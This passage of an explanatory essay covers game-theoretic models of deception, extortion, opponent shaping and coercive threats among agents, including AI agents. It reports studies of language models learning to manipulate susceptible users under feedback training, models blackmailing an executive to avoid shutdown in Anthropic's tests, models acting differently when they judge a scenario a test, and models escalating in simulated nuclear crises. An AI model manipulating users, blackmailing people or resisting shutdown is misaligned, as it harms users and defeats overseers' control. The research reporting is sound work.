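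A shallower agent cannot protect itself just by reasoning more carefully at its own level. To model an agent one level above it, it would have to model an agent that is already modelling it, which leads to problems of self-reference (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024). *ℵ-IPOMDP*, the same paper, suggests that the shallower agent can still notice when another agent's behaviour fits none of its models, and become defensive.

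### Too much suspicion

An agent can also reason too deeply for the opponent it faces. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, simulated a sender that divides one unit of money with a receiver in each of 12 rounds. The receiver accepts or rejects each offer, and if it rejects, both get nothing for that round.

The simplest senders are either reactive or random. A reactive sender starts by offering nothing, raises its offer after a rejection and lowers it after an acceptance. A random sender picks its offers by chance, regardless of the response. A trusting receiver can usually tell them apart from the first offer. It keeps rejecting a reactive sender's offers until they approach half. Rejection doesn't affect a random sender's later offers, so the receiver accepts any offer that meets its minimum.

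A deceptive sender exploits this by opening with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, which a reactive sender would almost never do. The receiver concludes that it faces a random sender and stops resisting. The deceptive sender then offers the bare minimum in every round. These offers do not reveal the deception, because a random sender is exactly as likely to produce a run of tiny offers as any other particular run. The receiver updates its probabilities correctly throughout, but it never considers the true explanation, so the guarantee that a Bayesian target does not lose on average does not apply.

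A sceptical receiver detects the sender's deception and deceives the sender in return. It rejects low offers to make the sender think its minimum acceptable offer is higher than it is, and some senders then offer more.

The same receiver does badly against an honest reactive sender. It expects a clever opponent disguised as a random one, and the reactive sender's very low opening offers do not match this expectation. It wrongly concludes that the sender is random and accepts most offers. Because a reactive sender raises its offer only after a rejection, the receiver never sees the evidence that would correct its mistake. The less sophisticated trusting receiver would have held out for about half. The sceptical receiver also takes about five rounds, instead of two, to recognise a sender that really is random.

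Designers of agents meant to resist manipulation therefore have to test them with simple and honest partners too, because an agent that does well only against deceivers could lose more from its suspicion than it saves.

### Extortion in a repeated game

In the games so far, the agent with the deeper model of the other usually gained. An agent can also exploit another by following a fixed rule and letting the other adapt to it.

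The standard setting is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two agents choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting scores more in any single round, but over many rounds each agent can reward or punish what the other did before.

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that simple strategies can force an unfair split in this game, which researchers had long thought impossible. An agent using one, the extorter, cooperates with a probability that depends only on what happened in the previous round. With the strategy in the table, the extorter's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is three times the co-player's. In the third column, *x* is the extorter's payoff and *y* is the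 co-player's.

| Previous round | Payoffs (*x*, *y*) | (*x* − 1) − 3(*y* − 1) | Chance that the extorter cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 0, 5 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the co-player cooperated | 5, 0 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column starts from 1 if the extorter has just cooperated and from 0 if it has just defected, and adds the third column divided by 26. This makes the third column the expected change in the extorter's behaviour, multiplied by 26. Over a long game those changes must cancel out, because the extorter cannot switch from cooperating to defecting more than once without switching back in between. The third column therefore averages zero whatever the co-player does, and the average payoffs satisfy

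average *x* − 1 = 3 × (average *y* − 1).

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a general proof along these lines. The wider family of strategies, in which one player fixes a linear relation between the two payoffs, is called zero-determinant because the original proof used determinants.

If the co-player always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds and defects in the other 4. The co-player's average payoff is then 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or 1.91. The extorter's is (3 × 7 + 5 × 4)/11 = 41/11, or 3.73, which is more than it would get if both always cooperated. If the co-player tosses a coin in every round, it averages 1.52 and the extorter averages 2.56. If the co-player always defects, both end up with 1. The co-player therefore does best by always cooperating, but this also gives the extorter its highest payoff.

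This is a form of coercion, but the extorter never announces a threat. The co-player can discover the terms only by playing, and no single move reveals them, since the extorter cooperates fairly often and looks like a somewhat unreliable partner.

As the extorter demands a higher multiple, its best possible average approaches 4.33 while the co-player's approaches 1, which the co-player could get by defecting. The extorter therefore has to leave the co-player some reason to cooperate. Press and Dyson prove that a longer memory does not help the co-player, because any strategy that uses a longer history gives the same average scores against the extorter as some strategy with a memory as short as the extorter's.

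The outcome depends more on whether the co-player thinks about the extorter's reasons. Press and Dyson simulated a co-player that made small changes to its strategy whenever they raised its own score, facing an extorter that demanded a multiple of 5. In every run, the extorter ended up with its maximum score of 3.94 and the co-player with 1.59. A co-player with theory of mind can instead refuse to cooperate, which lowers both scores, in the hope that the extorter will settle for less. The game then becomes one of making and rejecting offers. But if the extorter has set its strategy and no longer responds (Press and Dyson say it has "gone to lunch"), refusing achieves nothing. The extorter therefore benefits from understanding its opponent when it chooses a strategy, and from sticking to that strategy afterwards.

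The same mathematics can support a fair agreement. An agent that cooperates with probabilities 1, 2/3, 1/2 and 1/3 after the four outcomes in the table gives its co-player an average score of exactly 3, whatever the co-player does. In an online discussion of the result, *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), Press suggested that two agents who understand this could agree to set each other's scores at 3. If one broke the agreement, the other could temporarily lower the violator's score.

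### People who refuse to give in

Extorters did poorly against people in an experiment reported in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014). Sixty students each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, without knowing what they were playing against. Two programs extorted. The other two were generous, meaning they encouraged cooperation but were not designed to earn more than the student. The payoffs were the ones above, in units of 10 euro cents.

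The students would have earned the most by cooperating in every round, whichever program they faced. They cooperated in 67.7 percent of rounds with the generous programs but in only 34.2 percent with the extorting ones. The stronger extorter, which also used a multiple of 3, still beat its opponents, but it averaged 19 cents a round, and full cooperation would have earned it about 37. The generous programs averaged about 24 cents. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extorter never cooperated.

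Hilbe and colleagues describe this as costly punishment. Cooperating 10 percent less often against the stronger extorter cost a student about 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. But some of the result could come from a simpler habit of copying the other side's last move. Across the experiment, people cooperated 81 percent of the time after the other side had cooperated and 22 percent after it had defected. An extorter defects more often than a generous program, so anyone with this habit would cooperate less with it, even without noticing the unfairness. The habit still protects people from extortion. Someone who always copies the other side's last move ends up with the same average payoff as the extorter. Since the extorter's average payoff above 1 is fixed at three times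 the other player's, the two can be equal only if both average 1.

Other experiments show that people do not always resist. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports that people cooperated as much with extorting programs as with generous ones and gradually gave in. Half of the extorting programs scored more than they would have from mutual cooperation. What people know about their opponent may explain part of the difference. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) notes that extortion works well on people who have learned that they face an institution with a predefined strategy, and less well in short games. This fits the theory, since resisting cannot change the behaviour of an opponent whose strategy is fixed.

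People also try extortion themselves. In the 2016 experiment, one player in each group played against two others at once. In some groups, that player could replace one partner every ten rounds with someone who was sitting out. Of the 29 players with this power, 13 became extorters, compared with 1 of the 17 without it. Among players with this power, extorters averaged 27.1 cents per interaction and the others averaged 22.1. Without an advantage of this kind, extortion tends to backfire. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* found that human extorters beat their partners but earned less than generous players until the experimenters added a €10 bonus for winning. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that attempts at extortion succeeded only in games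 where extortion was part of an equilibrium, and that cooperation broke down in the other games.

### Who adapts faster

Extortion works on an opponent that adapts, so the speed of adaptation matters. Hilbe and colleagues studied this in 2012 with simulated populations whose members copy or inherit successful strategies. Extortion does not last in a single large population, because extorters become more common as they succeed and so meet each other more often. When two extorters meet, they hold each other to a payoff of 1.

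The result changes when the players come from two separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, or animals and the microbes living inside them, so extorters never meet each other. If one population adapts faster, it gains at first by adjusting quickly to the other. In the long run, the slower population learns to extort the faster one, because fast adaptation lets the slower side shape what the faster side learns. In one simulation, the slower population ended up with more than 90 percent of the surplus.

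AI researchers call the deliberate use of this effect opponent shaping. An ordinary learning agent treats the other agent as part of its surroundings, and two such agents usually learn to defect against each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness). A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent will adjust its strategy to increase the opponent's own payoff. The LOLA agent calculates how its behaviour would change that adjustment, and how the adjustment would then affect the LOLA agent's payoff.

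Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a simpler way to get the same effect. Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the agent's average in that situation. The difference is called the action's advantage. Their method replaces the agent's own advantage, *A*₁, with

*A*\* = *A*₁ + *βγHA*₂,

where *A*₂ is the opponent's advantage from the same round, and *H* is the total of the agent's own past advantages, with recent ones counting more. The number *γ* discounts the future, and *β* sets how much weight the agent puts on shaping its opponent.

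For example, suppose cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 compared with its average and raises the opponent's by 2, with *β* = 1 and *γ* = 0.9. An ordinary learner considers only its own −1 and cooperates less. If past dealings have gone well for the agent, so that *H* = 2, then *A*\* = −1 + 0.9 × 2 × 2 = 2.6, and it learns to cooperate more. If they have gone badly and *H* = −2, then *A*\* = −4.6, and it learns to defect. The agent thus learns to reward an opponent that has treated it well and to punish one that has not.

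Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's update has a similar form. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, their agents learned something close to tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's last move. In a coin-collecting game, the agents cooperated with one another and avoided exploitation by an opponent that always defected. To calculate *A*₂, however, an agent needs to know or estimate what its opponent gains. In one negotiation game, the researchers made both sides' values public, because using the opponent's values would otherwise have given their agent an unfair advantage.

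A shaping agent aims to maximise its own long-run payoff and shapes its opponent as a means to that, so nothing in this mathematics makes it fair. Against an opponent that simply adapts to its surroundings, the agent may gain most by teaching it to cooperate even though the agent often defects. An opponent that shapes back will not learn that lesson, so mutual cooperation may be the best either can get. Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family of strategies as extortion, and Press and Dyson's formula gives tit-for-tat when the multiple is set to 1 and the reactions are as strong as possible.

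Both outcomes also occur with language models. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trained LLM agents to steer the learning of others through play alone. The shaping agents led their opponents to outcomes that favoured the shaper in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and two other games of conflict, and to outcomes better for both in games where the two sides' interests were closer. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses Advantage Alignment in training to look for strategies that cooperate but resist exploitation.

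### Agents that adapt within a conversation

Large language models can adapt without retraining through in-context learning, which means adjusting their behaviour to what they have seen in the current conversation without changing their trained weights. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, show that in-context learning can make an agent vulnerable to extortion. Their experiments used small neural networks instead of language models, playing 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma.

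The researchers first trained an agent only against opponents with randomly chosen fixed strategies. The agent learned to work out which strategy it faced and switch to the best response during the game. They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. Because the frozen agent adapted to its opponent, the new agent learned to extort it by pushing it into cooperating on unfair terms. Finally, they trained two extorters against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during the game, training reinforced the change, and both became more cooperative.

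These stages can also happen together. Weis and colleagues trained agents that played half their games against other learning agents and half against random fixed strategies, without telling them which was which. The agents learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers identified the opponent at the start, or removed the fixed strategies, the agents ended up defecting, so better information about the other side left both worse off. An agent that already knows its opponent has no need to adjust during the game, so the opponent has less to shape.

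The paper presents this as a promising way to train cooperative agents, because language models already learn in context and train on varied material. But the agents cooperate because each can put pressure on the other, and the frozen agent lacked that protection. A company that deploys a model with fixed weights may put it in a similar position if someone else can train an agent against it for thousands of games. The experiment used small networks, so it cannot show how easily this would work on a large language model, but a tester could repeat the second stage by training an agent to profit from the model and then examining how the agent does so.

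### Targets whose preferences change

An influencer can also change what its target wants. Most of the mathematics of AI training assumes that preferences stay fixed, but *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) introduces a model in which the AI system's actions can change them. A person in this model can have different sets of preferences, each with its own way of scoring the same event.

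Suppose a system chooses a user's news for ten days. At first, sober reports are worth 5 a day to the user and sensational ones are worth 2. After one day of sensational reports, the user's taste changes and sensational reports become worth 9 a day.

| Plan | Value by the user's original preferences | Value by the user's preferences each day |
|---|---|---|
| Sober reports for ten days | 50 | 50 |
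| Sensational reports for ten days | 20 | 2 + 9 × 9 = 83 |

A system that adds up the user's satisfaction on each day and maximises the total will choose the sensational reports. It accepts a loss of 3 on the first day to make the user easier to please. The system intends this change by Ward and colleagues' test, because if the user's taste were certain to change anyway, the system would do better to show sober reports on the first day, for a total of 86.

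Judging every plan by the original preferences would prevent this and protect the news reader's taste. But the same numbers could describe a tutoring program that offers piano lessons, which bore a student at first and delight them later, and the rule would block those lessons too. So would requiring a plan to be acceptable under both the original and the later preferences. No calculation on these figures can distinguish the two cases, because the difference is whether the change is good for the person or one they would endorse.

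*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight ways of defining what an aligned system should aim for when preferences can change. All of them can either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. The paper also shows that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable influence if preferences can change. Training on user feedback carries this risk because a rating reflects what the user thinks after the system has had a chance to influence them.

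Also in 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues used simulated users to test what such training does to language models. The models learned to manipulate susceptible users. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving well with the rest.

Training on user ratings can favour a model that manipulates only susceptible users. Suppose users rate honest help 7 out of 10, while manipulation gets a 10 from the 2 percent who are susceptible and a 3 from everyone else. Manipulating everyone gives an average rating of 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 3 = 3.14, so training would discourage it. Manipulating only the susceptible users and helping the rest honestly gives 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 7 = 7.06, slightly more than the 7 for honesty. A model that can tell the users apart therefore gets a small but steady reward for doing so. The overall rating rises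 by less than 1 percent, and a test on 30 randomly chosen users would have a 55 percent chance of including no susceptible user.

Unlike the deceptive fruit buyer, a model trained this way need not reason explicitly about its users' beliefs. Alon and colleagues distinguish deception that an agent plans using a model of its opponent from deception that it learns by trial and error. Feedback training can produce the learned kind because it strengthens whatever behaviour earned high ratings from each type of user. A tester who searches the model's reasoning for a plan to manipulate may therefore find none, even though the model treats susceptible users differently.

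## Threats: when they work and when they are carried out

The extorter in the repeated prisoner's dilemma never has to announce a threat, because its co-player learns the terms by playing. In a one-off interaction the target can't learn this way, so the influencer has to say what it will do and give the target a reason to believe it. This is difficult because carrying out a threat usually hurts both of them.

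Suppose the supplier owes the buyer a delivery, and the supplier's agent demands an extra payment of 4 before sending it. The agent says it will withhold the delivery if the buyer refuses. Withholding it would cost the buyer 10 and the supplier 2.

| Outcome | Buyer | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | −4 | 4 |
| Buyer refuses, supplier delivers anyway | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer refuses, supplier withholds | −10 | −2 |

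Solving this game starts with the last move. Once the buyer has refused, withholding the delivery leaves the supplier 2 worse off, so a rational supplier delivers. A buyer that foresees this refuses. The same reasoning rules out the equilibrium in which the buyer gave in to the supplier's original threat to stop its other deliveries, because a supplier that can reconsider after a refusal would keep delivering.

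### How likely a threat has to look

Real targets do give in, so they must think the influencer might carry out its threat. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first given in 1959, Ellsberg (1968) worked out how likely that has to be for the target to comply. In his game, the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can then punish or accept. In the supplier case, refusing costs the buyer 10 times the probability that the supplier withholds, and paying costs it 4. The buyer should therefore pay if it thinks that probability is at least 4/10, or 40 percent, a threshold Ellsberg called the critical risk.

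Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion* retells one of the lecture's examples. In 1958 a woman handed a New York bank teller a note saying that her glass contained acid, and the teller gave her $3,420. If the teller's loss is 0 for resisting unharmed, 20 for handing over the money and 100 for getting acid in the face, the critical risk is one in five, so he could have been right to pay even if he thought the glass probably held water.

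The calculation assumes that paying makes the buyer safe. If the supplier might withhold the delivery even after being paid, the buyer's decision depends on how much paying reduces the probability of losing the delivery. If that probability is 10 percent after paying, the buyer should pay only if it is at least 50 percent after refusing. An influencer therefore has to convince its target that it will carry out the punishment if the target refuses, but not if the target complies.

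Now suppose the supplier has bound itself, so that it will certainly withhold if the buyer refuses. If the buyer refuses with probability *r*, the supplier's expected payoff from making the threat is

4(1 − *r*) − 2*r* = 4 − 6*r*,

which is positive as long as *r* is below 2/3. A threat can thus be worth making even if it fails more often than it succeeds. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, points out that threats and promises have opposite costs: a promise costs its maker something if it works, and a threat if it fails.

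The supplier can lower its risk further by threatening only a chance of harm, which Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance. If it commits to a 40 percent chance of withholding after a refusal, the buyer still has just enough reason to pay. The supplier's expected loss after a refusal falls from 2 to 0.8, so the threat is worth making unless the buyer refuses more than five times in six.

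### Sources of credibility

Ellsberg lists four ways to make a threat plausible, and each changes a different part of the supplier's problem.

The supplier can make its threat to withhold the parts credible by binding itself irrevocably, which removes the option of delivering after a refusal. It can also deposit 3 with a third party and agree to lose the deposit if it delivers after a refusal. Delivering would then cost it 3 and withholding would cost it 2, so it will withhold. It can also make the buyer unsure what would be rational for the supplier, for instance by hinting that another customer wants the same parts. If the hint is false, the supplier is using deception to coerce the buyer. Finally, the supplier can appear irrational or actually be irrational.

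The most extreme method Slantchev describes for binding oneself to a threat is an automatic response that nobody can stop, such as the doomsday device in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. That device failed to deter anyone because the Soviets had not told the Americans about it. An automatic system sensitive enough to catch every real attack will also sometimes react to a harmless event, and nobody can then call it off.

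Delegation is less mechanical. An influencer can hand the decision to someone who is more willing to carry out the threat, or to someone it cannot recall. This is another case of Schelling's point that weakness can be strength in bargaining. AI agents may make such delegation easy. The supplier could instruct its agent to withhold the parts if no payment arrives by noon, and give up its own access to the agent until then. But the buyer must know about the instructions and believe that the supplier cannot override them. In Slantchev's example, a US president tells a foreign leader that Congress will reject a deal, but the leader does not believe that Congress can constrain a president.

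A binding threat also needs a clear trigger. Slantchev describes salami tactics, in which the target takes a series of steps, each too small to trigger the punishment. The buyer could pay 3 of the 4 and promise the rest later, and an agent with crude instructions might not know whether that counts as a refusal. Demands for action also need a deadline, or the target can agree and then delay indefinitely.

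The ability to make believable commitments is not harmful in itself, since an honest supplier needs it to offer a warranty. The Cooperative AI Foundation makes this point in describing a grant to Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, to develop measures of coercive capabilities in AI systems. A tester who finds that an agent can make believable commitments has therefore learned something about its capability both to coerce and to cooperate.

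### Reputation and repeated play

An influencer that cannot bind itself may still carry out a threat to impress later targets, but it is not obvious that this is rational. If everyone knows how many buyers the supplier will face, it has no reason to punish the last one, so the last buyer refuses. Punishing the second-to-last buyer then gains the supplier nothing either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. Reinhard Selten described this puzzle in 1978. In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a little doubt about the influencer resolves it.

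Suppose buyers think there is a 20 percent chance that the supplier's agent has fixed instructions to withhold after every refusal. Otherwise it is free to choose. A single buyer would refuse, because 20 percent is below the critical risk of 40 percent. But suppose the agent faces two buyers in turn, and the second can see how the agent treated the first. A free agent that punishes the first buyer loses 2, but it might pass for an agent with fixed instructions and get 4 from the second. In equilibrium, a free agent punishes the first buyer's refusal 37.5 percent of the time. The first buyer therefore faces a total risk of

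0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5,

and it pays. The second buyer has then seen no refusal and no punishment, so it still thinks the chance of fixed instructions is 20 percent and refuses. The supplier gets its 4 without ever having punished anyone, and only because a second buyer was watching.

Targets also have reputations. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in encourages others to make threats, so yielding can cost much more than the demand itself. If paying 4 now brings a 50 percent chance of one more demand for 4, and refusing now would prevent that demand, then paying costs an expected 6 and the critical risk rises from 40 to 60 percent.

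The same essay also covers counterthreats. Suppose the buyer can respond to a withheld delivery by cancelling an order, at a cost of 5 to the supplier and 1 to itself. If the buyer is certain to cancel, withholding costs the supplier 7 instead of 2 and the buyer 11 instead of 10. The buyer's critical risk falls to 36 percent, which makes it slightly more inclined to pay. But the supplier now gains from the threat only if the buyer refuses less than 36 percent of the time, down from 67 percent. The counterthreat works by discouraging the supplier from making the threat. However, it also has a credibility problem, because the buyer would gain nothing by cancelling the order once the supplier has withheld the parts.

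### How much to demand

The buyer is much better off meeting a demand of 4 than losing 10, so a committed supplier could ask for more. If the supplier knows the buyer's loss and can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, it should ask for just under 10.

John Nash studied a more balanced case in 1953. In his model, each agent first commits to what it will do if they fail to agree, and then they bargain. The result is the Nash bargaining solution, measured from the outcome in which both carry out their threats. Here that outcome is −2 for the supplier and −10 for the buyer, so they gain 12 in total by avoiding it. They split this gain equally, which moves the supplier from −2 to 4 and the buyer from −10 to −4. The buyer therefore pays the supplier 4.

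When agents can settle in money, the payment in Nash's model is half the difference between what the threats would cost the two sides. Each agent therefore picks the threat that maximises the other's loss minus its own. Suppose a supplier's threat would cost the buyer 10 and the supplier 2, so the buyer pays 4. If the buyer commits to cancelling an order at a cost of 6 to the supplier and 1 to itself, the two threats together would cost the buyer 11 and the supplier 8, and the payment falls to 1.5.

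In this model, a threat that would hurt the influencer more than the target is useless. *Factors of extortion scenarios* also lists a greater loss for the target among the conditions for successful extortion. Slantchev, however, rejects the common claim that a credible threat must hurt the opponent more than the side making it. The disagreement seems to come from different bargaining rules. Suppose withholding would cost the buyer 10 and the supplier 20. If the supplier has visibly committed itself to withholding unless it is paid, it can still demand 4, and the buyer does best to pay. But the threat is worth making only if the buyer refuses less than one time in six, and the example assumes that the buyer cannot haggle or make threats of its own. A threat that would hurt the influencer more is riskier to make, and harder to make credible without commitment, but it can still work.

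### Why influencers carry out threats that hurt both sides

Nobody carries out a threat in Nash's model, because each agent knows exactly what the other stands to lose. The same is true of the first model in Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, which treats a coercive demand between states as an ultimatum backed by the threat of war. With full information, the coercer demands the most that the target would give up to avoid war, and the target always accepts.

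Private information changes this. Suppose a withheld delivery would cost the buyer 10 with probability 0.9, but only 3 otherwise, because some buyers have spare parts in stock. The supplier cannot tell which kind of buyer it faces. It has two sensible demands:

- If it demands 3, every buyer pays, and it gets 3.
- If it demands 10, only buyers without spare parts pay, and it gets 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2 = 8.8.

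The example assumes that a buyer pays when the demand equals its loss, which leaves it indifferent. A committed supplier demands 10, and one time in ten it ends up withholding the delivery. The buyer then loses 3 and the supplier loses 2, although neither made a mistake given what it knew and both would have been better off with a payment of 2.

A buyer's claim to have spare parts would not be credible, since every buyer would make it. If the supplier could see each buyer's stock, it would demand 3 from buyers with spare parts and 10 from the rest, and it would never have to carry out the threat. But all of the gain would go to the supplier, so a buyer with spare parts has little reason to show its stock.

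The supplier risks demanding 10 instead of 3 only if the probability that the buyer has spare parts is below 7/12, or 58 percent, which matches Sechser's formula for these costs. As that probability rises from zero to 58 percent, the supplier carries out its threat more often. Above 58 percent, it demands only 3 and never carries out the threat. Sechser concludes that coercion is more likely to succeed against targets with a reputation for resolve, because coercers ask them for less. In this example, that is true only once the probability passes 58 percent and the supplier lowers its demand.

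Sechser also argues that greater power can make coercion fail more often. If 60 percent of buyers have spare parts and the losses are those above, the supplier makes the safe demand of 3. If it could do twice as much damage, buyers would lose 20 or 6. The safe demand would then earn the supplier 6, while demanding 20 would earn an average of 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 2 = 6.8. It would therefore demand 20, and 60 percent of buyers would refuse. Sechser's historical example is the Soviet Union's demand for Finnish territory in 1939. Stalin expected an easy victory and barely lowered his demands. Finland refused, and the war that followed may have killed 127,000 Soviet soldiers, though Finland eventually gave up more land than Stalin had asked for.

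If the two sides may meet again, targets have a further reason to resist. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a second dispute with the same stakes. If a buyer without spare parts pays now, it reveals that it is vulnerable and can expect a demand of 10 next time. If it refuses, it loses 10 now, but the supplier takes it for a buyer with spare parts and later demands only 3. To get a buyer without spare parts to pay in the first dispute, the supplier therefore has to lower its demand from 10 to 6.5. Buyers with spare parts still refuse, and the supplier has to carry out the threat against them to learn which buyers are which.

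### When both sides commit

Threats can also end badly without any private information about losses, if both agents commit themselves before seeing what the other has done. Slantchev uses a crisis game in which each side can escalate or hold back. If only one escalates, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both escalate, each gets −5, and if neither does, each gets 0. In the equilibrium where both sides behave alike, each escalates 20 percent of the time. Both therefore escalate 4 percent of the time, and each side's expected payoff is −0.2.

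If one side "burns its bridges" by visibly making it impossible to hold back, the other can only choose between −1 and −5, so it gives way and the committed side gets 1. But if both sides can burn their bridges at the same moment, each risks the other doing so too, and the option can leave both worse off. With Slantchev's payoffs, there is an equilibrium in which each commits with probability 3/13, or 23 percent, and they otherwise play the original game. The chance of disaster rises from 4 percent to 7.7 percent, and each side's expected payoff falls to about −0.38.

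Better prediction may not solve this. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents that can read each other's source code. The influencer has no reason to make a threat if it foresees that the target will refuse, but the target has reason to give in if it foresees that the influencer has committed itself regardless. The essay finds no obvious answer. It repeats an argument that the worse predictor may have the advantage, because the better predictor sees the other's commitments and has to adapt to them. The extorter that had "gone to lunch" benefited in the same way.

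An equilibrium also assumes that each side has correctly anticipated the other's strategy. AI agents that different companies built in isolation may have no basis for doing so. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* relaxes several assumptions of the usual theory of agents that can read each other's code. In its model, agents that make commitments need not reach a Nash equilibrium. Two such agents could each hold a commitment that fails against the other but would have worked against almost anyone else. Some researchers would therefore rather make executed threats less harmful than try to prevent them all. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) attempt this in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* by redirecting threats towards something the target's owner does not care about.

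### Blackmail

A blackmailer uses information to gain power over someone, as when the supplier threatens to tell the buyer's bank that the buyer is short of cash. Legal scholars have long found blackmail puzzling because it is often lawful to reveal a secret and lawful to ask someone for money, but unlawful to offer silence in exchange for payment.

In the model, blackmail differs from a withheld delivery in that the influencer often loses little by revealing a secret, and so needs little commitment to be believed. If a newspaper would pay 1 for the story, the blackmailer would reveal it after a refusal even without commitment. The blackmailer's power also lasts only as long as the secret, so carrying out the threat ends that power.

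The third difference, which helps the target, is that a blackmailer can keep a copy and so has trouble promising that a payment will be the last. Suppose the target would lose 10 from disclosure, the blackmailer is certain to disclose if the target ever refuses, and each payment of 4 is followed by another demand with probability *p*. A target that always pays expects to lose 4/(1 − *p*) in total. If *p* is above 60 percent, this exceeds 10, and the target does better to let the secret out at once. To get paid, a blackmailer therefore has to convince the target that it will stay silent if paid, as well as that it will disclose if refused.

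An AI agent with access to a company's email may come across secrets without looking for them. In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of what 16 models would do in that position. In the best-known scenario, a model managing email at a fictional company learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Explicit instructions against such behaviour made it less common but did not stop it.

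The scenario removed most of what an agent normally loses by making a threat. A supplier that punishes a buyer loses 2, but a model facing deletion has no later dealings to lose. An agent with almost nothing to lose has reason to make a threat even if the target will almost certainly refuse. Anthropic had also deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so the rates do not measure how often an agent would blackmail someone in ordinary use. The results do show that the models could recognise a secret as leverage and write a usable threat without being told to.

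Anthropic later reported that its own models, from Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 onwards, no longer blackmailed anyone in this test. Later models could do well partly because they recognise a scenario that has become famous. In the original tests, when Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real, the model resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in fewer than 7 percent of those where it concluded that it was being tested.

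### Threats between models in simulated crises

The email tests counted threats, but the targets could not respond. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) put models on both sides. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and separately chose what they would actually do. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

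Threats rarely made the other side back down. Payne could observe the response to 268 of the models' actions at the nuclear level, which ranged from alerts to attacks. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of them, and after only 18 percent of those that involved using nuclear weapons or went further. Without knowing how often opponents de-escalated after milder actions, it is hard to tell whether the threats had any deterrent effect. In the supplier example, though, a threat that failed three times in four would not have been worth making.

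No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. The most accommodating action models took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of actions. The design may partly explain this, because every game produced a winner and a concession would have moved a losing model closer to defeat. But models have also resisted threats in a very different setting. Smith and colleagues found that targets called the threat irrelevant in 77 percent of their rejections.

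The models differed in how they used their credibility. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time at low levels of conflict. In the middle range of the scale, where it first used nuclear weapons, it went further than it had announced in 70 percent of cases. Its opponents did not adjust, although their record of its past moves showed this pattern. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's opponents rated it as highly likely to follow through on its aims, but it reliably held back, so its credibility did not deter them from escalating. It lost all four of these games, despite having the larger nuclear arsenal.

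GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a time limit, reversing its record in games without one. In one of the timed games, it announced a serious escalation on turn 18 but did far less. On the next and last turn, it chose a large nuclear campaign. Its opponent, Gemini, had noted its habit of not following through and predicted a conventional attack. The empty threat thus failed and also led Gemini to discount the next one.

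That game ended in all-out nuclear war, which GPT-5.2 had not chosen. The simulation sometimes replaced a model's action with a more extreme one to imitate accidents and broken communications, and only the affected model could see this. Models launched all-out nuclear war three times, twice through such accidents and once by Gemini's deliberate choice. In both accidents, GPT-5.2 had already escalated to a level from which a single error could lead to total war, much like an influencer that makes a threat with an element of chance.

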